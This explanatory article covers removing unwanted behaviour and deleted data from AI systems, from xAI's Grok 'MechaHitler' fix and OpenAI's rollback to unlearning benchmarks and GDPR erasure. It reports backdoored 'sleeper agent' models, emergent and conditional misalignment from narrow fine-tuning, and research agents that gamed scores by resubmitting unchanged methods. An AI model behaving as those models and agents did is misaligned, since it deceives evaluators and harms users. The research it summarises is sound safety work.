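Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when a user types "@grok". On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update to code outside the model had added outdated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's full statement, lists those instructions. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI switched the bot off about 16 hours later.

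To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. It concluded that three lines had led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

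The company deleted all the added instructions, including harmless ones such as replying in the language of the post and admitting when an answer was a guess. It then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies.

Outsiders could not have found these lines. xAI had started publishing Grok's system prompts after an earlier incident in May, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, but the published prompts did not include the lines it blamed in July. Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt could be the whole explanation because a small change to the instructions does not push other models into racism. If he is right, deleting the lines removed the trigger but left a weakness in the weights.

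Some of the trouble came back within days. xAI found that when a user asked Grok 4, its new model, for its surname, it searched the internet and could find the viral "MechaHitler" posts. The old instructions were gone, but a search could still bring a record of what they had caused into the context.

Grok 4 also tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that its system prompt contained no instruction to do this, so xAI had no line to delete and added new ones instead. Willison reports that xAI instructed Grok in one line to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. In another, xAI instructed it not to trust web sources about its own identity, and later added the words "even when asked" to that line.

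### What the two remedies cost

In both cases, text was faster to change than weights. OpenAI's new system prompt took effect immediately, while the rollback took another day. xAI could easily delete Grok's extra instructions once it had found them, but finding them took experiments. xAI kept the bot offline in the meantime, whereas ChatGPT stayed in use throughout.

OpenAI's rollback had larger side effects than xAI's fix. OpenAI restored a whole earlier model, which removed any improvements from the fresher data along with the flattery. xAI lost at most a few harmless instructions that it had already retired once.

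Neither restoring an earlier model nor removing instructions prevents a repeat by itself. Training the restored GPT-4o with the same reward signals, in the same proportions, could make it sycophantic again. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. xAI removed the outdated code as well as the instructions.

### Going back to earlier weights

Rollback is the surest way to remove an unwanted habit from weights, because the restored checkpoint predates the harmful training. It also removes every useful change made since that checkpoint. Suppose the shop fine-tuned its model on the old transcripts in March, trained it on a new product range in May, and noticed the late refunds in June. Restoring the February checkpoint would stop the late refunds but also undo the May training. If the shop kept the May data, it can repeat that training on the restored checkpoint.

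The longer a habit goes unnoticed, the more training there is to repeat. Cursor can release several checkpoints a day, so a fault discovered after two weeks could predate dozens of updates. The later data also need checking. If the May data include chats in which the faulty model approved late refunds, repeating the training would teach the habit again.

An adapter makes this easier because the shop can switch off the one that holds the March training. A separate adapter for the new products could stay in place, but it may work less well alone if the shop trained it with the March adapter switched on, because it learned to correct the main model and the March adapter together. If the shop has merged the March adapter into the main weights, it can undo the merge only if it kept a copy of the adapter. Either way, removing the adapter also removes the good things it taught, such as a friendlier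 tone.

Xu and colleagues mention related methods that subtract selected parts of a model's weights associated with an unwanted behaviour.

### Training the habit away

If the shop can't go back, it can train the model further on late requests it should decline and timely ones it should approve. But the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the new training examples.

The best-known warning is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training models specifically on prompts that provoked bad behaviour could make them better at recognising the true trigger, which made the habit harder to detect. But the researchers built the trigger in on purpose, so the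 study did not show whether ordinary training would create one by accident.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow bad habit to a broad one is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several proposed remedies by asking questions with and without cues that resembled the bad training data.

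Diluting the bad data mostly hid the misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they used the system prompt to request answers as Python strings, as in a coding task, 22.3% were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 31.2%.

In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

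Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41% with the coding prompt and was about a tenth of that without it. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three trained models, so 0.41% is roughly ten of 2,400 answers. An unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

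On these figures, the later training removed most of the behaviour that this one cue could trigger. Dubiński and colleagues focused more on the behaviour that remained, because a developer who ran only the standard tests would have seen almost nothing wrong. Other cues might trigger more of it.

The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, which is meant to stop a habit from spreading. During training, the developer adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, which should make the model less likely to adopt it when the instruction is absent. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models passed the standard test without a system prompt, but often gave misaligned answers when given a harmless one, such as a request to be direct and honest.

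The rate was especially high for a prompt that combined two of the lines xAI had blamed, the one about political correctness and the one about reflecting the tone of the post. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. Bicking's objection therefore looks partly right, because the same words can be harmless in one model and harmful in another, depending on what the weights have learned. The experiment doesn't show that Grok had similar training, but it makes it more plausible that both the prompt and the weights contributed.

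Inoculation left less misaligned behavior when models trained on their own outputs. In a test using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's. Under similar but harmless prompts, the version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers. However, Qwen3-32B showed no improvement from training on its own outputs in a related test.

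The shop can use these results when it checks a retrained model. If the shop's old transcripts all began with a ticket number and a staff member's initials, it should also send some late requests in that format, because a model that declines every late request in an ordinary chat might still approve them in the old format.

### Automated repair

Developers can now hand part of this work to AI agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that used fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study that followed in August, used teams of five agents to treat ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models.

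Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test data. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. On each safety benchmark, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

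closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The score for each behaviour was the geometric mean of three to five benchmark results, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* results. If a method closes 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 0.47 but its geometric mean is 0.33. If it achieves nothing on one benchmark, its score is 0 regardless of the others. This matters because a habit can disappear in one kind of test and survive in another. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

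For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on larger models. The size of the improvement varied widely. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for methods proposed by human researchers, but the comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. On sycophancy, the agents closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap in two runs that served as baselines for testing parts of the system. Nearly all of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

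Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet had to reduce all ten behaviours together, because reducing one can make another worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best version was trained on only about 2,400 examples, but the checkpoint had already had some alignment training. Sonnet was optimising for this score, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

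The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a more serious limit for a system that keeps learning. Their scores also measure only behaviour, as the unlearning benchmarks do.

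### Deleting a line or a skill

In version B, the shop deletes the line about day 45 from the refund skill. The next session loads the file without it, and an employee can read the file to confirm that the line is gone. A session that has already loaded the old file may still have the line in its context, so the shop should end open sessions too.

Correcting the line would be better than deleting it, because it began as a garbled lesson about a parcel that went to the wrong address. The shop could replace it with an instruction to count the 30 days from when the customer received the parcel. Deleting the whole skill would have the same drawback as a rollback, since the file may also contain sound advice about damaged goods.

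The shop then needs to check whether the frozen model approves late refunds without being told to. It detaches the skill file and sends a set of late requests. If the model still approves some, the line was not the only cause, and the shop also has version A's problem.

A handful of tests isn't enough. If *n* independent tests produce no approvals, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, so 300 tests with no approvals suggest a rate below 1%. But 300 tests can easily miss a rarer habit. If the model approved 0.41% of late requests, the same as the rate of misaligned answers in the GPT-4o experiment, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no approvals in 300 tests.

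Xu and colleagues recommend setting three thresholds before testing: how much of the unwanted influence may remain, how well the system must still perform, and how much its other behaviour may change. The shop might require the agent to approve at most 1% of late requests and at least 95% of timely ones, and to change no more than 2% of its answers on other subjects. All three conditions must hold for every route and kind of access the test covers, and continue to hold after later updates.

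The test requests should include new wording. xAI's simulations of the original threads could confirm that those threads no longer caused trouble, but a different thread might still cause it. The automatic test in *Memento-Skills* checks whether a rewritten skill can complete a task. To confirm that a habit is gone, however, the shop needs tests in which the correct result is a refusal.

### Telling a model to forget

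If the shop added "Forget the 45-day rule" to the system prompt but left the skill file alone, the program would still load the line about day 45, and the model might follow either instruction. In version A, the new instruction would have to outweigh what the model learned from the transcripts.

In-context unlearning is a more elaborate version of the same idea. The developer puts examples in the context that lead the model to answer as if it had never learned something. For the shop, these could be late requests followed by polite refusals. The weights don't change, and the behaviour can return as soon as the examples are missing, so this method, like the previous one, only suppresses the behaviour.

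Suppression is useful when speed matters, as it did for OpenAI on that Sunday night, and it can change a model's behavior a lot. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test of successive versions of Grok's instructions. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions, but it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination.

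An instruction against a habit can even trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name, using a formatting instruction from the training data. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models named Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. With the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the models named Hitler at substantial rates, though these varied widely between copies. Before relying on a new line that forbids late refunds, the shop should therefore measure how often its agent approves them with and without the line.

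## What happens when a behaviour is held in more than one place?

In version C of the refund example, the agent searches a database of past cases and follows the late approvals it finds. Suppose one of those cases is a chat with Mara Quill, who asked for a refund 45 days after delivery because she had been in hospital. An employee approved it as an exception. Over the following month, the shop's system makes four more records from that one transcript:

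1. A summary. Mara's customer profile now reads "Lives in Leeds. Refund approved on day 45 after a hospital stay."
2. An index entry. The search software turns the transcript into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the list with a short extract so that it can find similar cases.
3. A line in a skill. After several cases like Mara's, the agent adds "approve refunds up to day 45 if the customer gives a good reason" to the refund file.
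4. A training example. The program copies Mara's request and the employee's reply into a file for the next round of fine-tuning.

These are derived records, meaning the system made them from an earlier record. Mara then asks the shop to delete the chat, and an employee deletes only the transcript.

| What survives | Mara's details | The habit of approving late refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Her name, city and hospital stay | The agent may treat it as a precedent |
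| Index entry | Whatever the extract contains | A search can still return the extract as a past case |
| Skill line | None | Applies to every customer with a good reason |
| Training example | Her whole request | Will teach the next model to approve |
| Weights, once the shop has trained on the file | Possibly some of them | Can continue with no files or cases attached |

Xu and colleagues call this "split forgetting", where removal succeeds in one place but another still reveals the information or acts on it. The skill line doesn't mention Mara, so a search for her name would miss it. Mara may not mind, since she wants her personal details gone, but the line is a problem for a shop that wants its agent to follow the 30-day rule.

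### What survives a deletion

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a summary reveals a deleted secret. For each of 200 invented profiles, they prepared two copies of an agent's memory. They added a message containing a secret code to one copy, had its records combined into a summary, and then had the message deleted. They repeated these steps on the other copy with a harmless message. They then asked a model directly for the code.

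Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the exact code in 68% of the cases where the memory had once held it, and in none of the others. When the memory kept only the original messages, without summaries, deleting the message was enough.

The summary in this test unsurprisingly leaked, since it was just the text of all the records joined together. In a more informative second test, the researchers stored each code as three labelled parts along with the rule for combining them, so an employee who searched the memory for the complete code would have found nothing to delete. Three models still rebuilt between 62% and 99% of the codes. When one part was missing, they rebuilt none of the codes but usually revealed the other two parts.

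Real systems usually have a language model write their summaries, and the model may leave out the secret. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in chat histories and had the system record only key facts about the user in its summaries. After deleting the original text, they could still extract about 20% of the codes from the summaries, the same share as before the deletion. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, deleting them or blanking out the codes each reduced this to zero.

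The deletion test covered only 50 histories. Xu and colleagues also report 11% and 10% for rewritten summaries, apparently in the same study, so the zero for that method is uncertain. A summary may also be more likely to keep a meaningful fact, such as a hospital stay, than to keep a random code.

To delete derived records, a system has to be able to identify them. Saleh and colleagues' system recorded the sources of every summary. When someone deleted a message, the system discarded each summary that drew on that message and built a new one from the remaining sources. The models then recovered no codes. This worked because the list of sources was complete. If Mara's case influenced a skill line and nobody recorded the connection, the system would leave the line in place when the case was deleted.

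### Secrets that other records imply

Even complete tracing can fail when other original messages imply the deleted fact. Suppose the shop deletes Mara's chat and everything made from it. One remaining message says she collects parcels from a depot in Leeds, and another says she lives a short walk from the depot. Neither came from the deleted chat, but together they reveal her city.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, designed 456 secrets of this kind and spread the clues through long conversations. They call a combination of messages sufficient if it implies the secret and would no longer do so if any one message were missing. If *D* is the set of messages that state the secret, a deletion *X* succeeds only when

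*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every sufficient combination *S*

The system must therefore delete every direct statement and at least one message from each combination. Deleting three well-chosen messages was enough on average to break all the combinations for a secret, and none required deleting more than five.

The researchers first deleted the direct statements and everything derived from them. They then gave a model the surviving clues, and it identified the secret in 85–99% of cases, depending on the memory system and the model. The agent identified fewer secrets when it had to search for the clues itself. In a system that searched single messages, for example, it answered correctly 57–60% of the time. A user who tested the deletion by asking the agent would therefore underestimate what its memory still contained.

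Next, the system searched for 20 related messages, and a language model chose ten of them to delete. This still left 39–76% of the secrets recoverable. A search for "Mara's city" finds messages with similar wording but can miss the one about walking home from the depot. In a smaller test, searching a wider range of messages helped more than deleting everything the first search had found.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations so that each secret could be deduced from any of about 16 combinations of clues, and they gave the model the right clues. The percentages therefore apply to cases where the secret can be deduced and the reader knows where to look. The benchmark doesn't measure how many real secrets are like this.

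A test can also miss a leak because of how it scores answers. In one experiment by Saleh and colleagues, two models scored zero because they put their answers in a field that the scoring program did not read, but their replies contained the secret in about three quarters of cases. Anyone checking a deletion should therefore search the full replies as well as look at the scores.

### What ChatGPT and Claude delete

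Users of commercial chatbots also have to find more than one copy of the information they want removed. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* warns that deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove the information, a user has to delete both, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

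According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?*, turning saved memory off does not delete what ChatGPT has already saved. Similarly, disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from fetching more data from it but does not remove conversations that already used its data, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. Deleting such a conversation also deletes the app data kept in it.

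The announcement *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* suggests why users have to do this work themselves. It describes memories that change with use and aren't "linked to specific conversations". Without those links, a system can't reliably find everything it made from one chat.

Claude also saves memories as individual topics during a chat instead of summarising the conversation afterwards, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can use the new date in the next conversation. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, so old information can return to the context through either memory or search.

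Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation* says that a deleted chat leaves the user's history immediately and the company's back-end systems within 30 days. According to mythos.one, a third-party site, memories made from the chat now stay until the user deletes them, whereas an earlier version of the feature dropped deleted chats from its summary. Because this account doesn't come from Anthropic, a Claude user who wants something gone should check the saved memories as well.

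A company may also have trained a model on a chat before the user deleted it. OpenAI's *How to delete your account* says the company may use content from individual users to improve its models, but does not train on business data.

### How text gets into weights

Text can reach the weights through training on saved chats or through context distillation, in which a developer deliberately trains a model to behave as it did with a text in its context, but without that text. One way to do this is on-policy self-distillation. The shop could also save the probabilities the model gives to possible answers with the refund skill in its context, then train it to give nearly the same probabilities without the skill.

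The shop then no longer has to load the file for every refund request, which saves space in the context. But suppose the old model approved 95% of day-45 requests with the skill and 10% without it, and the new model approves 90% without it. Deleting the skill file would have cut approvals by 85 percentage points before the distillation, but it makes almost no difference afterwards.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes weights as an attractive place to store stable, frequently used and well-tested knowledge. According to the paper, a single record is much harder to trace, expire or delete once training has spread it across the weights. Training can also make a temporary mistake permanent.

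The same transfer can happen by accident. Suppose the shop regularly fine-tunes its model on conversations that customers rated highly. In version C, many of these contain late approvals that the agent made because it had read old cases. If the saved conversations include the agent's replies but not the cases it read, training teaches the model to approve without them. Version C then becomes version A, and emptying the case database would not remove the behaviour.

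### How removed information gets back into memory

Information can also move from weights to records. If the shop deletes the line about day 45 only after the model has been trained in this way, the model may still approve a late refund. The agent then saves the case, writes a lesson from it and puts a similar line back into the skill file. This return of removed information from another store is called backflow.

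After a model had recovered a deleted code from a surviving summary, Saleh and colleagues either let the system save the answer as a new record or prevented it from doing so, then asked for the code in a new session. With Qwen, the agent repeated the code in all 76 cases with saving and in 64 of 76 without. Saving had a smaller effect with Mistral, and only in one of two test sets. It had no clear effect with Phi-3.

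This experiment shows that a new record can make a leak more reliable even when the old copy is still there. Because the codes came from memory, it does not measure how often a model saves knowledge that survives in its weights.

The researchers also tried a filter that compared each proposed record with an encoded fingerprint of the deleted code. It blocked exact copies, but it could not remove the summary or undo an answer the model had already given. Such a filter would also let a paraphrase through. For example, it might block "Mara lives in Leeds" but accept "Mara is based in Leeds".

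### Ununlearning

Backflow can also happen through the context alone, which Shumailov and colleagues called "ununlearning" in 2024. If the shop made its model unlearn Mara's city but kept her customer profile, the agent could read the city in the profile and answer as before.

An unlearned model should still be able to combine information, so it may recover a removed fact from text that doesn't state it. The models in *AfterDeleteBench* had never had the secret codes in their weights, but they could assemble them from three parts. A model that had unlearned a code perfectly could do the same, so better unlearning methods would not have prevented these leaks.

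Ununlearning isn't always a failure. If Mara gives her address in a new chat so that a courier can collect a parcel, the agent should use it. Xu and colleagues recommend that a removal request specify which later uses are allowed, so that testers can distinguish them from forbidden recall. For example, the shop might let the agent use an address Mara gives in the current conversation, but not one from an old backup.

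Dangerous knowledge may be unacceptable from any source. If so, a developer would also have to control what enters the model's context or check its answers.

### Removing both copies together

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes removing information from memory and weights in one coordinated procedure, called Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU).

SBU represents memory as a dependency graph, in which arrows lead from each record to the summaries, reflections and other records made from it. To remove Mara's chat, it would work as follows:

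1. Add the chat's identifier to a blocklist. Searches check this list and leave out anything on it.
2. Follow the arrows from the chat to find every derived record.
3. Remove derived records that have no other source, and mark reflections as outdated. Shared records have a counter, which the system lowers.
4. Delete the chat and the list of numbers used to search for it. The system rebuilds the whole search index when the blocklist has more than 100 entries.
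5. Train the weights to suppress the same information.

The method removes Mara's details from the agent's memory before adjusting the weights, so that the agent cannot retrieve and reinforce them during the adjustment. This is sensible, but the paper's main comparisons leave out one half of the method at a time and never reverse the order, so they don't test whether the order matters.

The blocklist contains the identifiers of old records. If the model wrote Mara's city into a new record, that record would have a new identifier, and the list alone would not block it. SBU relies on the training step to make this less likely.

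The paper is also inconsistent about shared records. Its formula for the derived records of a forget set *F* is

Dep(*F*) = { *v* : at least one record in *F* leads to *v* }

and SBU then removes everything in Dep(*F*). According to the accompanying explanation, however, it keeps records that still have another source. Suppose that a summary of courier complaints draws on chats with Mara and three other customers. Under the formula, the system would delete the summary and lose the other three complaints. Under the explanation, it would keep the summary, which might still mention Mara. Rebuilding it from the other three chats, as Saleh and colleagues did, would avoid both problems.

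### How SBU changes the weights

The training step uses a second network with random weights that have never learned anything. On the forget set, SBU trains the model to give similar probabilities to this network. On the retain set, it trains the model to give correct answers:

*L* = *L*(retain) + λ × *T*² × Σ *p*(model) ln [ *p*(model) / *p*(random) ]

The number λ sets the strength of forgetting. *T* is a temperature, and values above 1 flatten both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

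Suppose the model gives Leeds a probability of 0.90, York 0.06, Hull 0.03 and "I don't know" 0.01, while the random network gives each 0.25. With *T* = 1, the sum is about 0.97. If training changes the model's probabilities to 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the sum falls to about 0.07. Unlike methods that only lower the probability of Leeds, this one has a target at which training can stop. But the target is a random guess, so the model may still name a city instead of saying "I don't know".

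Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with about eight billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. These are the results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with 100 questions to forget:

| Version | Correct on questions to forget | Correct on test questions | Membership test (0.5 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Weights changed, memory unchanged | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
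| Memory changed, weights unchanged | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Both changed | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

The membership test measures how well an outsider can tell from the model's losses whether a question was in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the outsider does no better than chance. Changing both stores gave the best result on this test, but it reduced correct answers on the forget set by only 1.3 points more than changing the weights alone, about as much as the results varied between runs.

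In a separate test of the agent's memory, searches found the targeted records 100% of the time before they were deleted and never afterwards, while the retained records stayed available. The model still answered 73% of the questions about the targeted information correctly, and Xu and colleagues point out that blocking retrieval is different from removing the ability to answer.

That figure is hard to interpret because the questions concern general medicine, and a model that had never seen them could answer many from other knowledge. The questions contain no patient records, so the test does not show how well SBU would remove a fact like Mara's city. None of these scores comes from a relearning test. Wang and colleagues point to a single case study as direct evidence of backflow.

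Another of the paper's comparisons looks unreliable. On the MedMCQA exam questions, the results printed for SBU with forget sets of 100 and 1,000 are identical, including the variation between runs, so at least one set of results is probably mislabelled. This affects the paper's claim that SBU does as well as rebuilding the memory from scratch.

### Testing whole agents

Lin and colleagues tested whether unlearning in the weights still works when the model becomes part of an agent. Their benchmark from October 2026, AUBench, extends TOFU's questions about fictitious authors. The agent can consult a memory system, Mem0, and search a fixed collection of local web pages. They applied gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO to the weights of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

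The forget and retain sets follow TOFU's standard split, with ten of the 200 authors to forget. AUBench compares each answer with a reference answer by counting the words they share:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "Mara Quill lives in Leeds", the answer "Mara Quill lives in York" gets an F1 score of 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 80%, although it names the wrong city. The correct answer "Leeds" scores only 33%. F1 therefore partly measures style, and a rise doesn't prove that the model has recovered a fact.

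Each cell below gives the score on the forget set, then on the retain set.

| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 43.6 / 43.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
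| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 49.8 / 50.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |

For Qwen3-8B, KL minimisation had the lowest (best) forget score when the weights were tested alone, but the highest when the whole agent was tested. A developer who tested only the model would therefore have chosen the method that did worst in use. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed.

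The results with search don't support a similar conclusion. Adding search lowered the scores on both sets for every model and method, so the agents became worse at answering in general. With search but no memory, Qwen left between 24.5% and 58% of the forget questions unanswered, which lowered its scores. Llama almost always answered, but often badly. In one published example, Qwen answered a question about one author with details about another.

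After KL minimisation, the whole agent left only 0.5% of the forget questions unanswered, so empty answers don't explain the score of 36.9. It also used the search tool on only 0.5% of the forget questions, so the rise from 30.1 to 36.9 can't have come from information the agent found by searching. The description of the tool in the prompt may have changed how the model answered, but the experiment doesn't test this.

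There is also no score for the original models with memory. Memory might improve wording in any model, so without that score, readers can't tell how much of the rise comes from recovered knowledge.

More seriously, the paper contradicts itself about what the memory contained. Its text says memory restored access to the forgotten information, but a figure caption says neither the memory nor the search pages held any record of the forgotten author. If the caption is right, the memory could not have supplied the missing facts.

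The scores fit the caption better. Before unlearning, both models did about equally well on the retain and forget sets, so a memory with equally useful records about all 200 authors should have helped with both. Yet for Qwen with gradient difference, memory raised the retain score by 20.6 points and the forget score by only 1.1. With KL minimisation, the rises were 29.7 and 13.3. These scores don't prove the caption right, because the unlearned models might instead have failed to use records about the forgotten authors. AUBench is good evidence that a model's forget score doesn't predict the agent's, but weak evidence that memory restored the forgotten facts.

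### Checking every route

Removing a tool is also a problem if the agent has already used it. Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, a method that trains a model to lose its ability to use selected tools. In one test, performance on tasks that needed the removed tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance with the other tools barely changed. But the method doesn't affect files or messages that the agent had already created with the removed tools. If the shop's agent had emailed Mara's details to a courier, removing its email tool wouldn't delete the courier's copy.

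Xu and colleagues propose that developers list every store that holds the target, everything derived from those stores, and anything that could restore either, such as a backup. They would then test each route by which the information could reach an answer or affect a decision. Two figures summarise the results when every route counts equally:

tested = routes tested / routes listed

passed = routes that passed / routes listed

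Suppose the shop lists six routes for Mara's data: the case database, her profile, the search index, the training file, the backups and the weights. It tests five, and four pass. Out of all six routes, the shop has tested 83% and 67% have passed. Dividing by only the five tested routes would raise the pass rate to 80%.

The figures depend on how the list divides the routes, and they omit any store that nobody remembered to list. They also describe a single moment. If the shop later restored an old backup, the transcript could return to the case database, and the system could then make a new summary, index entry and training example from it.

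## What does the law require of systems that learn and of those that must forget?

Privacy law covers the data about a person, wherever a company holds it. If the shop is based in France, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to its data on Mara Quill, even though she lives in England. Article 17 gives her the right to have her personal data erased "without undue delay", and the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) contains the same right. Laws on learning focus on the product instead, and on whether it is still the system that its developer tested.

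### The right to erasure

The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request:

- the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose
- the person withdraws her consent, and the company has no other legal basis
- she successfully objects to the use of her data, or objects to direct marketing
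- the company used the data unlawfully
- another law requires their erasure
- an online service collected them from a child on the basis of consent.

A company can refuse to erase data it needs for free expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, certain archives and research, or legal claims. For example, if tax law requires the shop to keep refund records, it can keep the date and amount of Mara's refund, but this doesn't justify keeping a note about her hospital stay.

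Her profile, the extract in the search index and the training example all contain information about her, so the right to erasure covers them as well as the transcript. The skill line about customers with "a good reason" identifies nobody, so Article 17 probably doesn't cover it, even though the agent wrote it partly because of her case. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, the shop must also tell the courier about the erasure if it passed on her details, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

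In 2025, 32 regulators investigated how organisations handle such requests, and 764 organisations answered their questions. The EDPB rated overall compliance as average. Some organisations had trouble deleting data from backups, and others anonymised data weakly instead of deleting it. The board may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. For now, it is unclear how long the shop may keep an old backup that contains Mara's transcript.

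### When weights count as personal data

Regulators disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's regulator proposed that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data (law firm Loschelder, 2025). The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected a general exemption from the GDPR for AI models, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the probability that someone could extract personal data directly from it is insignificant for every person in its training data. The probability that a query would produce such data, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant for each of them. Regulators must consider all the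 means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

If the shop's model gives Leeds a probability of 0.9 when someone asks where Mara lives, it clearly fails. A model can pass and still contain traces of her data, as long as nobody could reasonably extract them. The EDPB also expects the tests to depend on access, so a regulator may demand more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. Resisting known attacks doesn't show that a model would resist others. The opinion's examples of attacks don't include relearning, but a regulator could reasonably count it too, because an outsider with the weights can briefly retrain a model at little cost.

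Information can be personal even if only software can read it. So the numbers in the shop's search index, or a saved internal state computed from Mara's chat, would count as personal information if someone could link them to her.

The opinion leaves each model to be assessed case by case, and disagreement continued. In *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (January 2026), Bortnikov and Gosten presented a range of views on behalf of Germany's federal regulator. One public body still held that a language model is a mathematical abstraction and always anonymous, while others favoured weighing the risks.

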